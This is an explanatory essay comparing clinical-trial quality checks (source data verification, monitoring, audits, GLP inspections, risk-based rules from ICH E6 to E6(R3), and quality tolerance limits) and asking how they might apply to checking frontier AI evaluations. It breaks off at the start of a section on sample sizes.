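# Risk-based quality management in clinical trials and its fit for frontier AI evaluations

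## Monitoring, audit and inspection: who checks a study

In risk-based quality management, the organisation responsible for a clinical trial works out what matters most to the participants' safety and the reliability of the result, assesses what threatens those things, and sets its checks in proportion to the risks. Since 2013 regulators have encouraged this instead of the older practice of checking nearly every data point at every hospital. The standard for trials in people is Good Clinical Practice (GCP). It is set out in ICH E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common rules. Animal toxicology and other safety studies that do not involve people come under a separate standard, Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which requires quality assurance staff to inspect every study.

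Good Clinical Practice (GCP) and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) are both possible models for checking the safety tests that companies and governments run on advanced AI systems. But terms such as "inspection" and "quality assurance" have different meanings in GCP and GLP. Following one number through one trial is the easiest way to see the differences.

### One reading, from the medical notes to the analysis

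A hypothetical trial of a new blood-pressure drug has 800 participants at 40 hospitals. The company developing the drug is the sponsor, which is responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial. Each hospital is a site, where a doctor called the investigator is responsible for how the trial runs. The protocol, which is the trial's written plan, schedules eight visits for each participant. It also specifies that whether the drug works will be judged by the difference in systolic pressure (the upper figure of a reading) between people on the drug and people on placebo after six months.

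At the six-month visit, a nurse at one hospital measures a participant's blood pressure and writes 152/94 in the medical notes. That entry is a source record, the original from which all later records of the reading derive. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current GCP standard, the entry should be made at the time of the reading and show who made it, and any later change should leave the first version visible. The investigator is the first person who can notice something odd, because she must review her participants' data promptly and endorse the site's reported data at milestones agreed with the sponsor.

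A coordinator at the hospital then types the reading into an electronic case report form, which sends the data to the sponsor, but mistypes 152 as 125. The form may have automatic checks that flag missing or impossible values, but they would not flag 125 because it is an ordinary blood pressure.

A monitor, who works for the sponsor, can catch the error. The monitor opens the notes, during a site visit or through secure read-only access, and compares them with the form. If the two disagree, the monitor tells the site, which corrects the form while keeping the wrong entry on record. The sponsor's staff may not change the number themselves unless the investigator agrees in advance.

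The sponsor's data managers and statisticians receive the reading as one of about 6,400. They can see when one hospital's readings hardly vary or many are missing, and can send a monitor to find out why, but they cannot tell remotely that a single plausible value is wrong.

Before the final analysis, the sponsor closes the data to editing. In *Safe and efficacious artemisinin-based combination treatments for African pregnant women with malaria*, the plan for a trial at several sites, staff resolve all open queries, lock the database, and then run an analysis whose method they fixed beforehand. In the blood-pressure trial, a statistician's program would subtract each participant's starting pressure from the six-month figure and average the results for each group. The sponsor must have someone check that program and must keep each step traceable, so that anyone who doubts the published difference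 can trace it back to the nurse's reading of 152.

Auditors and government inspectors can enter this chain at any point. On request, the investigator must open the trial's records to auditors, inspectors, monitors and the ethics committee that approved the trial.

### What source data verification can catch

The monitor's comparison of the form with the notes is called source data verification (SDV). *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that SDV takes up 46% of monitors' time on site and accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

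The more times somebody copies a number, the more there is to verify. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes two separate comparisons in a cancer trial. SDV compared the paper forms with the patients' notes, and what the trial team called a quality control check compared the trial unit's database with the paper forms. Finding no errors in one comparison does not show that the other is free of them. Some trials have no copying step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a blood pressure monitor among its examples of devices that can send data straight into the electronic form, and a 2013 FDA notice gives fewer transcription errors as one reason to collect data that way. If the hospital had used such a device, nobody could have typed 125, and the trial monitor would have had no separate notes to compare with the form.

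Sponsors also choose how much of the data to verify. In the malaria trial, the monitor verifies at least 10%, and more at any site where the quality of data entry is unsatisfactory. Under the protocol in *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, the monitor also verifies more data, and visits more often, at sites with poor data or many protocol deviations.

Even at 100%, SDV can only show that two records agree. Hamidi and colleagues distinguish a discrepancy, which is a difference between two recorded values, from an error, which is a difference between a recorded value and the truth. If the nurse used a cuff that was too small and the participant's real pressure was 140, the notes and the form would both show 152 and the reading would pass. To find the bad cuff, someone would have to watch a measurement, look at the equipment, or notice that this hospital's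 readings are higher than those at other hospitals. People also make mistakes when they do SDV, which is manual work. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of its accuracy, only comparisons of one way of checking with another.

### Monitors, auditors and inspectors

The European Medicines Agency's text defines monitoring as overseeing a trial's progress and ensuring that those running it conduct, record and report it according to the protocol, written procedures, GCP and the law. Monitoring happens while the trial is under way, and SDV is only part of it. Monitors also confirm that participants gave consent before they joined, and that the site enrols only eligible people, stores the drug properly and reports adverse events on time. Monitors must have no part in the clinical conduct of the trial at the site they are monitoring. This makes them independent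 of the hospital but not of the sponsor, whose plan they follow and to whom they report.

An audit is a systematic and independent examination of trial activities and records to evaluate whether the processes for running the trial are good enough to ensure compliance. Auditors usually work for the sponsor too, although a contractor or a hospital can also carry out an audit. Auditors must be independent of the trial or process they are auditing, and the audit must be separate from routine monitoring. An auditor who came across the 125 would treat it mostly as evidence about the process, and would check whether the monitor had made the planned visits, whether anyone had followed up the mismatch, and whether other sites were making the same mistake. The guideline sets out how to conduct audits "when performed", so a trial may have no audit at all.

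In a regulatory inspection, a government authority officially reviews documents, facilities, records and anything else it considers related to the trial. The inspection can take place at the hospital, the sponsor, a contractor or anywhere else the authority thinks fit, and some of it can be remote. Inspectors work for the state, so unlike monitors and auditors, they do not depend on an organisation taking part in the trial. They can check the reading itself and how the monitors did their job, though regulators do not routinely ask to see audit reports.

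Quality control means checking that particular pieces of work meet the requirements. In a trial, it mainly takes the form of monitoring and data management, and the FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) calls monitoring "a quality control tool". Quality assurance means the planned and systematic arrangements for making sure that the whole trial complies. It includes auditing, and looking for the causes of serious failures so that the sponsor can correct them and prevent more. Changing 125 back to 152 is quality control, while discovering that the form lists the two pressures in a confusing order, or that the monitoring plan never sampled any six-month readings, is quality assurance. A regulatory inspection is outside the sponsor's system and can examine both.

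### The GLP rule: an inspection of every study

Before anyone gave the blood-pressure drug to a person, a laboratory would have tested it on animals. US federal regulations (21 CFR 58.35, reproduced by FindLaw as of January 2025) require every laboratory that runs such studies to have a quality assurance unit. For each study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff who direct and conduct it. The unit is still part of the laboratory, and its task is to assure the laboratory's management that the work conforms to the regulations.

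The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies and a copy of each protocol. It must inspect each study "at intervals adequate to assure the integrity of the study", which leaves the number of inspections to judgement. In a rat study of the blood-pressure drug, a member of the unit might watch the technicians on a dosing day and check their work against the protocol. The unit keeps a signed record of each inspection, with the date, the study, the phase, the inspector's name, the problems found and any action taken. It must immediately tell management and the study director (the scientist in charge) about any problem likely to affect the study's integrity.

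After the study, the unit checks that the final report describes the methods accurately and that the results reflect the raw data. It then signs a statement, included in the report, that gives the dates of its inspections and the dates it reported findings to management and the study director. Regulators can therefore see that someone independent of the study inspected it. Regulators also check the unit. The FDA instructs its inspectors to examine whether management supports the unit and whether anyone acts on the deficiencies it reports.

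The international version comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries accept one another's chemical safety data if laboratories follow common GLP Principles. Under these Principles (OECD, 1998), quality assurance staff have much the same duties. They verify the study plan, inspect to determine whether all studies comply, inspect the final reports and sign a statement for each. Here the statement also serves to confirm that the report reflects the raw data. GLP also allows facility-based inspections of a laboratory's premises and general services, and process-based inspections of procedures it repeats very often, so the experimental work of some studies may not be individually inspected. Not every national authority accepts this, according to the OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022).

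The term "inspection" can be confusing because a GLP inspection by the quality assurance unit is internal, while an inspection of a clinical trial is carried out by a government authority.

### What "full inspection" can mean

A claim that the blood-pressure trial had a full inspection could mean that monitors compared all 6,400 readings, and every other entry, with the source. It could also mean that they visited all 40 hospitals, or that an independent person inspected the trial as a study, even if that person went to only two hospitals and looked at fifty readings. Any of these can happen without the others. With remote access, a monitor can verify every reading without leaving the office, and a monitor who visits every hospital may verify a tenth of the data.

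The intensive monitoring that regulators have been moving away from covered every site and all the data. The FDA wrote in 2013 that companies running major efficacy trials typically visited sites every four to eight weeks, partly because they believed the agency preferred frequent visits with verification of all the data. The GLP rule requires every study to be inspected, but the OECD lets quality assurance staff check a sample when there is a great deal of raw data. So when sponsors stop verifying every data point in a trial, they drop a check that GLP does not necessarily require of its quality assurance staff. Trials can manage without that check, but this alone does not justify leaving some studies uninspected.

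Monitoring under GCP is quality control, while study inspection under GLP is quality assurance, so one cannot simply replace the other. GLP laboratories also have their own quality control, which consists of routine checking, measuring and testing to ensure that data are accurate. The OECD puts the study director in charge of this work and has quality assurance staff inspect it as they would any other part of the study. If a laboratory replaced its study inspections with monitoring, it would still have people checking the data, but nobody would be responsible for inspecting their work. The closest equivalent to a GLP study inspection in a clinical trial is the audit, which GCP does not require for every trial.

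Monitoring and quality assurance overlap in places. When a quality assurance unit compares a final report with the raw data, its work is close to SDV, and 21 CFR 58.35 uses the word "monitoring" for what the unit does. The two differ mostly in purpose. A monitor's findings help the site and the sponsor correct problems during the trial, while a quality assurance unit's findings help management, and later the regulator, judge how far they can rely on the study.

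### Frontier evaluations

A frontier evaluation tests a highly capable AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. Software called a harness gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and records what it does. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes the methods of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. In some of its tests the model answers a set of questions, and another language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In others the model works alone on a long task, such as breaking into a target computer system to find a hidden "flag". Experts also probe models by hand, and some studies compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Testers put a good deal of effort into elicitation,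 which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra training, added tools or ways around its safeguards, since a poor test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The institute estimated that its lightest round of testing, which is automated, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting, and that the most thorough takes several weeks.

Each run produces a transcript, which records all prompts, outputs and tool use, and a person or a program derives a score from it. The report on a model condenses many such scores into a judgement about what the model can do. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and regards evaluations as a key tool for deciding whether a system's safeguards are sufficient for deployment. It was also working towards capability thresholds, which are abilities that signal potentially severe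 risk and should trigger action to reduce it. The test results that count as crossing a threshold would be defined in advance. The institute did not think the science was mature enough to certify a system as safe. A model may also need to be tested again after a significant update, when it gains a new tool, or when an outsider finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

A mistake in one of these evaluations could lead a developer to release a model with safeguards that are too weak, so someone should check the evaluations too. Under GLP, independent quality assurance staff would inspect each one. Under GCP, the testing organisation would decide which data and processes the release decision depends on, concentrate its checks there, and keep audits and outside inspections in reserve. There is experience, and some experimental evidence, on how well the GCP approach works in clinical trials,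 but applying it to AI is only a proposal. It is unclear whether it would suit fast, repeated evaluations better than requiring an inspection of every study.

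## How the rules moved away from checking everything

Drug companies adopted the practice of sending monitors to every hospital every few weeks to compare every entry with the medical notes, though no regulator had required it and the guideline they were working from allowed sampling. From 2011 onwards, regulators mostly told sponsors that they were already free to check less, and gradually added duties about how to decide what to check. This history matters for applying the scheme to AI evaluations, because trials came to it from a habit of heavy checking that AI testing may not share.

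### The 1996 guideline and the habit around it

ICH finished its first GCP guideline in May 1996, when most trials ran on paper and a sponsor that wanted to see a hospital's notes had to send someone. ICH wrote that there was generally "a need for on-site monitoring, before, during, and after the trial". Centralized monitoring means evaluating the data from all sites as they accumulate. ICH let sponsors rely on it only "in exceptional circumstances", and even then they had to add measures such as training for investigators and extensive written guidance.

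The 1996 text was looser on verification. ICH left the sponsor to decide how much monitoring a trial needed, given its purpose, design, complexity, size and endpoints (the outcomes that will decide the result). It also accepted "statistically controlled sampling" as a possible way to choose which data to verify. The list of monitors' duties a few lines later reads more strictly. Monitors should check form entries, source documents and other records against each other, and verify that the data required by the protocol match the source. That item does not mention sampling, so a cautious company could take it to cover all the data, even though ICH had prefaced the list with "when relevant and necessary to the trial".

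American law was even vaguer. The regulation on sponsors' duties in drug trials, 21 CFR 312.50, requires "proper monitoring" without specifying a method, and the FDA's manual for its inspectors stated that the regulations prescribe no particular technique.

So neither ICH nor the FDA required 100% SDV. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) thought companies had misread the European rules as well. Its *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2013) lists over-interpretation and misunderstanding of the regulations among the causes of disproportionate checking, along with aversion to risk, a failure to set priorities, and the use of one model of monitoring for every trial. Incentives probably contributed too, because a company whose years of work depend on a marketing application has little reason to test how few checks an inspector will accept.

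Universities and public bodies visited trial sites much less often. According to the FDA, some government agencies and groups running cancer trials typically visited a site once every two or three years to confirm that it had the resources and training to take part. Large heart-attack trials such as ISIS and GISSI had no regular site visits, but regulators and doctors still relied on their results.

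### What 100% SDV cost and what it changed

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), put the cost of site visits devoted mainly to SDV at up to 25% of a trial's budget. This is a rough figure from a survey of drug companies in Sweden, and the lowest estimate for SDV that Hamidi and colleagues cite is at least as high. Even at 25%, the sponsor of a $100 million trial could be spending $25 million on such visits.

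Sheetz and colleagues studied what this spending achieved. Seven of the ten researchers worked for drug companies belonging to TransCelerate, a non-profit organisation for joint research projects, and three for Medidata, which sells software for trials. The team took the records of 1,168 completed studies, run by 53 sponsors, from a Medidata database. In every study, monitors had verified at least 30% of the data. The team attributed a correction to SDV if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor had verified the data from the same visit and no other query explained it.

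Only 3.7% of the entries changed after site staff first typed them in. Automatic checks in the form accounted for 1.4 percentage points of this, SDV for 1.1, and reviews by data managers, doctors and statisticians for 1.2. The median yield of SDV was 2.7% in cancer trials and 0.5% in studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

In the blood-pressure trial, 1.1% of the 6,400 readings is about 70, and correcting them would hardly change the result. If 400 people are taking the drug, changing one participant's six-month reading from 125 back to 152 raises the group's average by 27/400, or about 0.07 millimetres of mercury. Copying errors also tend to go in both directions and to occur in both groups, so many cancel out. Sheetz and colleagues describe a cancer trial in which researchers compared data that had gone through 100% SDV with the unverified data. The main conclusions were the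 same, but one secondary analysis changed. Full verification had also missed four ineligible patients.

However, an average over all entries can hide the errors that matter, and the team could not separate critical data from the rest. The FDA has warned that a few mistakes about endpoints, such as staff not following the protocol's definitions, can profoundly affect a result, as can a failure to report rare but important adverse events.

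The Medidata records on adverse events give less support to the case against SDV. A data manager at head office can see that a blood pressure reading is missing, but not that a migraine went unreported, because nobody expects a particular participant to have one. In the median study, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events within a day after a monitor had verified the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these reports would have arrived anyway, because laboratory results come in late and investigators take time to assess them. Sheetz and colleagues could not tell how many. Still, monitors at the hospital probably prompted a fair number of reports that a reviewer elsewhere would not have known to ask for.

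The team also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from audits at eight companies. About 11% related to SDV and 39% to source data review, in which a monitor reads the notes to check that the site is following the protocol and keeping adequate records, without matching numbers one by one. This comparison probably understates how useful SDV is, because auditors would find few copying errors where monitors had already verified most of the data.

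Sheetz and colleagues concluded that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. They declared no conflicts of interest, though drug companies stand to save a lot of money if regulators accept less SDV. Their figures are good evidence against comparing every number but weak evidence against visiting hospitals. The FDA also lacked strong evidence when it endorsed risk-based monitoring in 2013. It conceded that there were limited data to show that any method, including on-site visits, was better than another. Two studies comparing the methods, ADAMON and OPTIMON, were still running.

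### The steps from 2011 to 2023

**The British approach, 2011.** Since 2004, an EU directive had legally required everyone running a drug trial, including universities comparing treatments that doctors already used, to follow the principles of GCP. The European Commission proposed to publish guidance on which requirements non-commercial trials could relax, but never did. Some public bodies became reluctant to take part in trials, and others added procedures that made trials needlessly costly.

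In October 2011 the Medical Research Council, the Department of Health and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) responded with a joint paper, *Risk-adapted Approaches to the Management of Clinical Trials of Investigational Medicinal Products*. They sorted trials by how much doctors already knew about the drug. In a Type A trial the risk was no higher than in standard care, usually because participants took a licensed drug for its licensed purpose. Type B covered cases such as a licensed drug for a new disease, and Type C was mostly for unlicensed drugs. Sponsors of most Type A trials now only had to notify the MHRA, and could start after 14 days if it did not object. Simpler labelling and paperwork were also possible.

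The blood-pressure trial would have been Type C because its drug was new. But the type described only the danger from the drug. A trial of a familiar drug can still produce a wrong answer, so the three bodies wanted sponsors to separately assess the risks to participants' rights and to the reliability of the result, and plan their monitoring around those risks.

**The FDA guidance, 2013.** The FDA issued draft guidance on monitoring in 2011 and the final version on 7 August 2013. The draft was its first specific guidance on the subject since 1988, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Draft Guidance* (2011). In the final version, the FDA said sponsors could meet their legal duties with a mixture of methods, encouraged more centralized monitoring, and predicted fewer site visits. It suggested that full SDV, which compares all of a study's data with the source, might bring "minimal benefit",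 and that checking the most critical items for a sample of participants and visits might be enough. For instance, site staff might have to record everyone's weight and temperature, but monitors would learn little by verifying those records if a few mistakes in them could not change the outcome.

This was a generous reading of the 1996 guideline, which allowed sponsors to rely on centralized monitoring alone only in exceptional circumstances. The FDA acknowledged that it was emphasizing centralized monitoring more than had seemed feasible in 1996, but argued that ICH had intended its flexible wording to permit new methods.

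**The EMA reflection paper, 2013.** The EMA followed in November with a broader paper on managing the whole trial. Its inspectors kept finding avoidable problems in trials that were already expensive to oversee, and the agency concluded that current practices were "not proportionate to risk". It wanted sponsors to decide what mattered, simplify the design, and set limits on acceptable variation while they were still writing the protocol. Monitors could then concentrate SDV on the variables important to the trial's objectives and do less, or none, on the others.

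**E6(R2), 2016.** Until then, regulators had reinterpreted the ICH guideline without changing it. ICH (2016) revised the guideline itself on 9 November 2016, as E6(R2). Sponsors should now manage quality according to risk throughout the trial, take a systematic, risk-based approach to monitoring, and write down the reasons for their strategy. They could choose site visits, a combination of visits and centralized monitoring, or centralized monitoring alone where they could justify it. ICH added these passages to the 1996 text without removing the old wording, including the sentence about a general need for on-site monitoring.

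**E8(R1), 2021.** The next change concerned study design. ICH released a draft revision of its *General Considerations for Clinical Studies*, E8(R1), for consultation in 2019 and adopted it in October 2021. The revision introduced critical-to-quality factors, the attributes of a study that are fundamental to protecting participants or producing reliable results. Sponsors should identify these factors during planning and design the study to protect them. MRC/DH/MHRA had made the related point ten years earlier that the more robust a trial's design, the less its results depend on quality control.

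**Remote monitoring in the pandemic.** From March 2020 many hospitals could not admit monitors. In emergency guidance that month, the FDA advised sponsors to make more use of central and remote monitoring where visits were impossible. European regulators were more cautious. They were concerned that letting monitors read medical notes from outside the hospital would put patients' privacy at risk and create extra work for staff, so at first they accepted remote source data verification (SDV) only for a narrow group of trials. Sponsors' experience in the pandemic does not show whether visits are worthwhile, because so much else about trials changed at the same time.

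**The FDA's questions and answers, 2023.** In April 2023, the FDA expanded on its earlier guidance in *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations*. It repeated that sponsors could run a good trial without frequent routine visits to every site or extensive SDV, but most of the new material covered what sponsors should do instead. They should document how they assessed risks and how the assessment shaped their decisions, and FDA inspectors may ask to see this documentation. They should watch for likely events, unlikely events with serious consequences, and risks that nobody foresaw. If monitors check a sample, the plan should explain why the sample is representative. When monitors find an important problem at one site, the sponsor should have a way to determine whether other sites have it too.

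### The current guideline, E6(R3)

E6(R3) is a complete rewrite and no longer includes the sentence about a general need for on-site monitoring. Sponsors set the extent and nature of monitoring based on the risks they have identified. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, centralized monitoring can supplement site monitoring, reduce it, or "be used on its own".

The rules still include SDV. Monitors should check that the data marked as more critical in the monitoring plan match the source. They can check a sample, and should adjust its size when earlier checks or other signs suggest poor data. In the blood-pressure trial, the six-month readings would almost certainly count as critical, while participants' heights might not.

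| | 1996: E6 | 2016: E6(R2) | 2025: E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Generally necessary before, during and after the trial | 1996 wording remains, but the sponsor may choose other methods | Frequency depends on risk |
| Centralized monitoring alone | Only in exceptional circumstances, with added measures | Possible where the sponsor justifies it | Possible; the plan gives the reasons for the methods chosen |
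| Amount of SDV | Statistical sampling may be acceptable | 1996 wording remains, within a risk-based approach | Sampling possible, with a focus on more critical data |
| Monitoring plan | No specific provision; monitors follow written procedures | Tailored to the trial's risks | Tailored to risks and focused on what is critical to quality |

ICH adopted the principles of E6(R3) and Annex 1, which covers trials in general, on 6 January 2025. Both took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. Switzerland followed on 15 August, and the FDA published them as final guidance on 9 September, according to The CRC Toolkit, a website for research staff. Annex 2 covers trials that take place partly outside hospitals, fit into ordinary medical care, or use data from sources such as routine health records. ICH adopted it on 3 June 2026, and it will take effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's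 *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

Britain has also brought the principles into law, through amended regulations that took full effect on 28 April 2026. The MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* (2026) explains how to apply the regulations. The agency has dropped the Type A, B and C categories of 2011 and now expects sponsors to assess each trial individually.

### Which of these documents bind

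ICH cannot compel a company to do anything. Its guidelines gain force when a government writes them into law or a regulator takes them into account when applying the law.

In the United States, the binding rule is still the short requirement in 21 CFR 312.50 that sponsors ensure proper monitoring. The FDA documents of 2013 and 2023 are recommendations, and each includes a notice that "should" means suggested or recommended, but not required. A sponsor may use another approach if it satisfies the law. E6(R3) is also a recommendation in the United States.

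European law is more specific. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which replaced the earlier directive, requires the sponsor to monitor a trial adequately and to decide how much monitoring it needs by assessing the trial's characteristics. Sponsors must also take appropriate account of the ICH guidelines. The documents that explain how to do this are guidance, including the EMA's reflection paper and the EU recommendations *Risk proportionate approaches in clinical trials* (2017).

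Britain now goes furthest in requiring sponsors to use the risk-based approach. Its regulations adopt the principles of ICH E6, which include identifying in advance the factors critical to a trial's quality and keeping trial processes proportionate to risk. Sponsors must also have regard to the MHRA's guidance. A British sponsor can verify only a tenth of its data without breaking any rule on SDV. But inspectors may ask how it identified the critical factors, which risks it considered and whether its controls worked, and it could not answer those questions just by verifying all its data.

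## Deciding what is critical and how much to check

A sponsor that verifies only a tenth of its data needs a good reason for choosing that tenth. Under E6(R3), the sponsor first decides which features of the trial are critical to quality and what could go wrong with each, and then decides how many hospitals to visit and how many records to check.

### Critical-to-quality factors

ICH treats the quality of a trial as fitness for purpose, so critical-to-quality factors are the attributes that participants' safety and reliable results depend on. Principle 6 of the European Medicines Agency's text also includes attributes that are fundamental to interpreting the results and to the decisions based on them.

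FDA's *E8(R1) General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2022), the American edition of the ICH guideline on study design, counts a factor as critical if errors in it would make decisions based on the results unreliable or unethical. In the blood-pressure trial, the six-month reading is critical, and so is consent, even though a missing consent form would not change the average pressures. The list of critical factors should leave out minor issues, because perfection in every activity is rarely achievable or takes more resources than the benefit justifies.

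The MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* gives further examples, including random allocation, blinding (keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment), the correct use of eligibility criteria, and decisions about raising a dose or stopping. Some critical work happens away from the hospitals. *Critical to Quality Assessment Methodology* (Trevett, Emerson and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work for large drug companies, gives the example of cancer trials in which specialists who do not know which treatment each patient received read the scans centrally to judge whether the disease has progressed. A monitor comparing forms with notes at a hospital would learn little about how well the specialists read the scans, so the monitoring plan should cover the reading centre too.

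### Risk to participants and importance of the data

Under Principle 7, sponsors should keep trial processes proportionate to the risks to participants and to the importance of the data. For patients, the relevant risks are mainly those the trial adds to their usual medical care.

The two measures can differ. Suppose researchers count strokes to compare taking a common blood-pressure pill in the morning with taking it at night. Participants are in about the same danger as anyone else on the pill, so they need little extra safety monitoring. But the result might change doctors' advice to millions of patients, so the sponsor should take great care that strokes are counted the same way in both groups.

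Conversely, a trial can expose participants to considerable risk for data that hardly matter, such as when every participant has a liver biopsy for a side analysis that will not affect any decision about the drug. Under Principle 7, sponsors should also avoid unnecessary procedures, so they should probably drop the biopsy rather than check its records more carefully.

### The British categories

The British Types A, B and C graded only the danger from the drug. A sponsor with enough evidence could argue for a type other than the usual one. MRC/DH/MHRA suggested a starting level of monitoring for each type.

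| Type | Typical drug | Suggested monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Licensed, used as licensed or in an established way | Low: central checks, with visits only for concerns that cannot be settled otherwise |
| B | Licensed, but for a new disease or at a substantially different dose | Moderate: central checks that include safety data, with visits triggered by poor data or unusual numbers of serious adverse events |
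| C | Unlicensed | Higher: closer checks that safety data are complete, usually including site visits |

The sponsor was to add monitoring aimed at any other design weaknesses it could not remove, whatever the trial's type. The MHRA warned in *Risk-Adapted Approach to clinical trials and Risk Assessments* (2022) that the type was not a risk rating, since a Type A trial might involve vulnerable people or hazardous procedures. It also advised caution about using one overall score to decide the monitoring, because a low total can hide a dangerous weakness.

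The MHRA has since retired the categories, but keeps a faster route for "notifiable" trials. A trial may qualify if it uses a licensed drug in an accepted way, closely resembles a trial approved in Britain in the past two years, or is already approved in the EU, elsewhere in the European Economic Area or in the United States. According to Jones Day's *UK clinical trials enter a new regulatory era* (2026), trials involving children or pregnant or breastfeeding women do not qualify.

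### The six steps in an invented trial

Section 3.10.1 of E6(R3) divides risk management into identification, evaluation, control, communication, review and reporting. A hypothetical trial enrols 400 people at 20 hospitals. All of them have narrowed leg arteries that make walking painful, and none has diabetes. Half take a licensed diabetes drug for six months and half take a placebo. The primary endpoint is how far each person can walk in six minutes at the end of treatment. Under the old British scheme this trial would have been Type B, because the drug is licensed for a different disease.

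The sponsor begins identifying risks by bringing together a doctor, a pharmacist, a statistician, a data manager and a monitor. They agree that the walking test, blinding, consent and protection from low blood sugar are critical, and for each factor they ask what could go wrong. Klatte et al. (2023), who developed a risk assessment for university trials in Basel, do this by writing down a condition the trial depends on, such as visits taking place on time, and then a scenario in which that condition is not met.

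Next, the team evaluates each risk by its likelihood, how easily someone would detect it, and its impact on participants or the results.

| Risk | Likelihood | Ease of detection | Impact | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants miss the final walking test | Medium | Easy: the entry is blank | High if many do | Wider visit window, paid transport, a limit on missing results |
| Staff encourage some walkers more than others | Medium | Hard: the distance looks normal | High | Fixed script, training, a monitor watching tests |
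| A participant's blood sugar falls too low | Low | Moderate: it can look like tiredness | High | Exclusion of people at special risk, questions at every visit |
| Blood results reveal who is on the drug | Medium | Hard | High | Laboratory withholds results unless they are dangerous |
| Staff mistype a participant's weight | Medium | Moderate | Low | Automatic check in the form |

Detection deserves its own column because a hidden problem can continue for the whole trial. The second risk is harder to detect than the first, and SDV would not catch it because the notes and the form would show the same distance. ICH does not prescribe a way to combine the three judgements. If a sponsor scored each from 1 to 3 and multiplied them, a rare, obvious and fatal event would get 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a common, obvious and trivial one.

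The FDA advises sponsors to first remove risks by changing the protocol where they can, then use monitoring for those that remain. Here the team allows the final test to take place within four weeks instead of one, so a participant with a cold can come back later.

The sponsor then tells the hospitals and the laboratory about the risks and what each must do. The MHRA's 2022 guidance strongly recommends making one person responsible for seeing that the planned actions happen, since a risk assessment can easily be filed without changing how the trial is run.

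During the trial, the team reviews whether its controls are working. If monitors find that staff at most hospitals follow the script, the sponsor can visit those hospitals less often. If two hospitals replace their research nurses, it may need to visit them again. At the end, the sponsor describes important quality problems and what it did about them in the clinical trial report.

The monitoring plan follows from the table. A monitor visits every hospital soon after its first participants join, watches a walking test, and checks everyone's consent. Later the monitors verify a sample of the final distances but none of the weights. Statisticians compare the hospitals' data centrally, and the plan specifies which findings should lead to another visit. The plan also gives reasons for these choices, so an inspector should be able to trace any check to the risk it addresses.

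It is less certain that following these steps produces a better trial. Klatte et al. tested their risk assessment and its accompanying computer dashboard by interviewing six users from two trials. They acknowledge that the assessment's effect on the safety and success of trials has not yet been shown.

### A limit on missing results

For the first risk in the table, the sponsor sets a quality tolerance limit in advance. This is an acceptable range for a measure across the whole trial. (A similar measure for a single hospital is called a key risk indicator.) In 2016 ICH told sponsors to set such limits, and *Quality Tolerance Limits’ Place in the Quality Management System* reproduces the wording. In E6(R3), ICH asks for acceptable ranges only "where relevant".

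In earlier trials, 3% of participants missed the final walking test, so the sponsor expects 12 of the 400 to have no result. It sets the limit at 6%, or 24 people. If each person independently has a 3% chance of missing the test, the total follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 3.4. The limit is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of 24 or more people missing the test is about 1 in 800. If that many do, either 3% was the wrong expectation for this trial or something is causing people to miss the test.

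The trial passes the limit when a 25th person misses the test. The sponsor does not have to stop the trial, but it must evaluate whether there is a systemic problem and whether to act. For example, 14 of the 25 may have been at one hospital that lost its research nurse. Those missed tests would share a cause, and the remedy would be local. If the 25 are spread across all 20 hospitals, the visit may be too demanding.

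The sponsor also needs to know which treatment the missing people were taking. MRC/DH/MHRA point out that a randomised comparison can remain reliable with incomplete data, as long as data quality does not differ systematically between the groups. If 20 of the 25 were on the drug and felt too ill to walk, the people left in that group would make the drug look better than it is. Someone outside the blinded team, such as an independent committee that reviews safety data, would have to make this comparison.

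The limit of 24 is fairly insensitive. If the true rate of missing results were 6%, twice what the sponsor expected, the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of exceeding it. At 9%, the chance would be about 98%. The sponsor also wants to find out before the trial ends, while there is time to act.

*An Overview of Current Statistical Methods for Implementing Quality Tolerance Limits* (Kilaru, Amodio and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes secondary limits that give an early warning. In its example, the sponsor of a 300-person trial expects 4% to stop the drug early and sets the limit at 12%. As the data come in, staff compare the running total with a level that ordinary variation would exceed only about 5% of the time. In the walking trial, that level is 10 once 200 people are due to have taken the final test, so an 11th missing result would prompt the sponsor to investigate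 while half the participants have yet to take it.

Percentages can mislead early in a trial. Two missing results among the first 30 participants is a rate of 6.7%, but there is a 23% chance of at least two even if nothing is wrong. Kilaru and colleagues suggest waiting for about 30 participants before the first review, and using a simple count in very small trials. They accept that frequent reviews produce more false alarms, because an alarm only starts an investigation.

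### How many records to sample

The monitors also have to decide how many of the final distances to compare with the notes. ICH allows sampling but doesn't specify a sample size, so the sponsor has to work one out.

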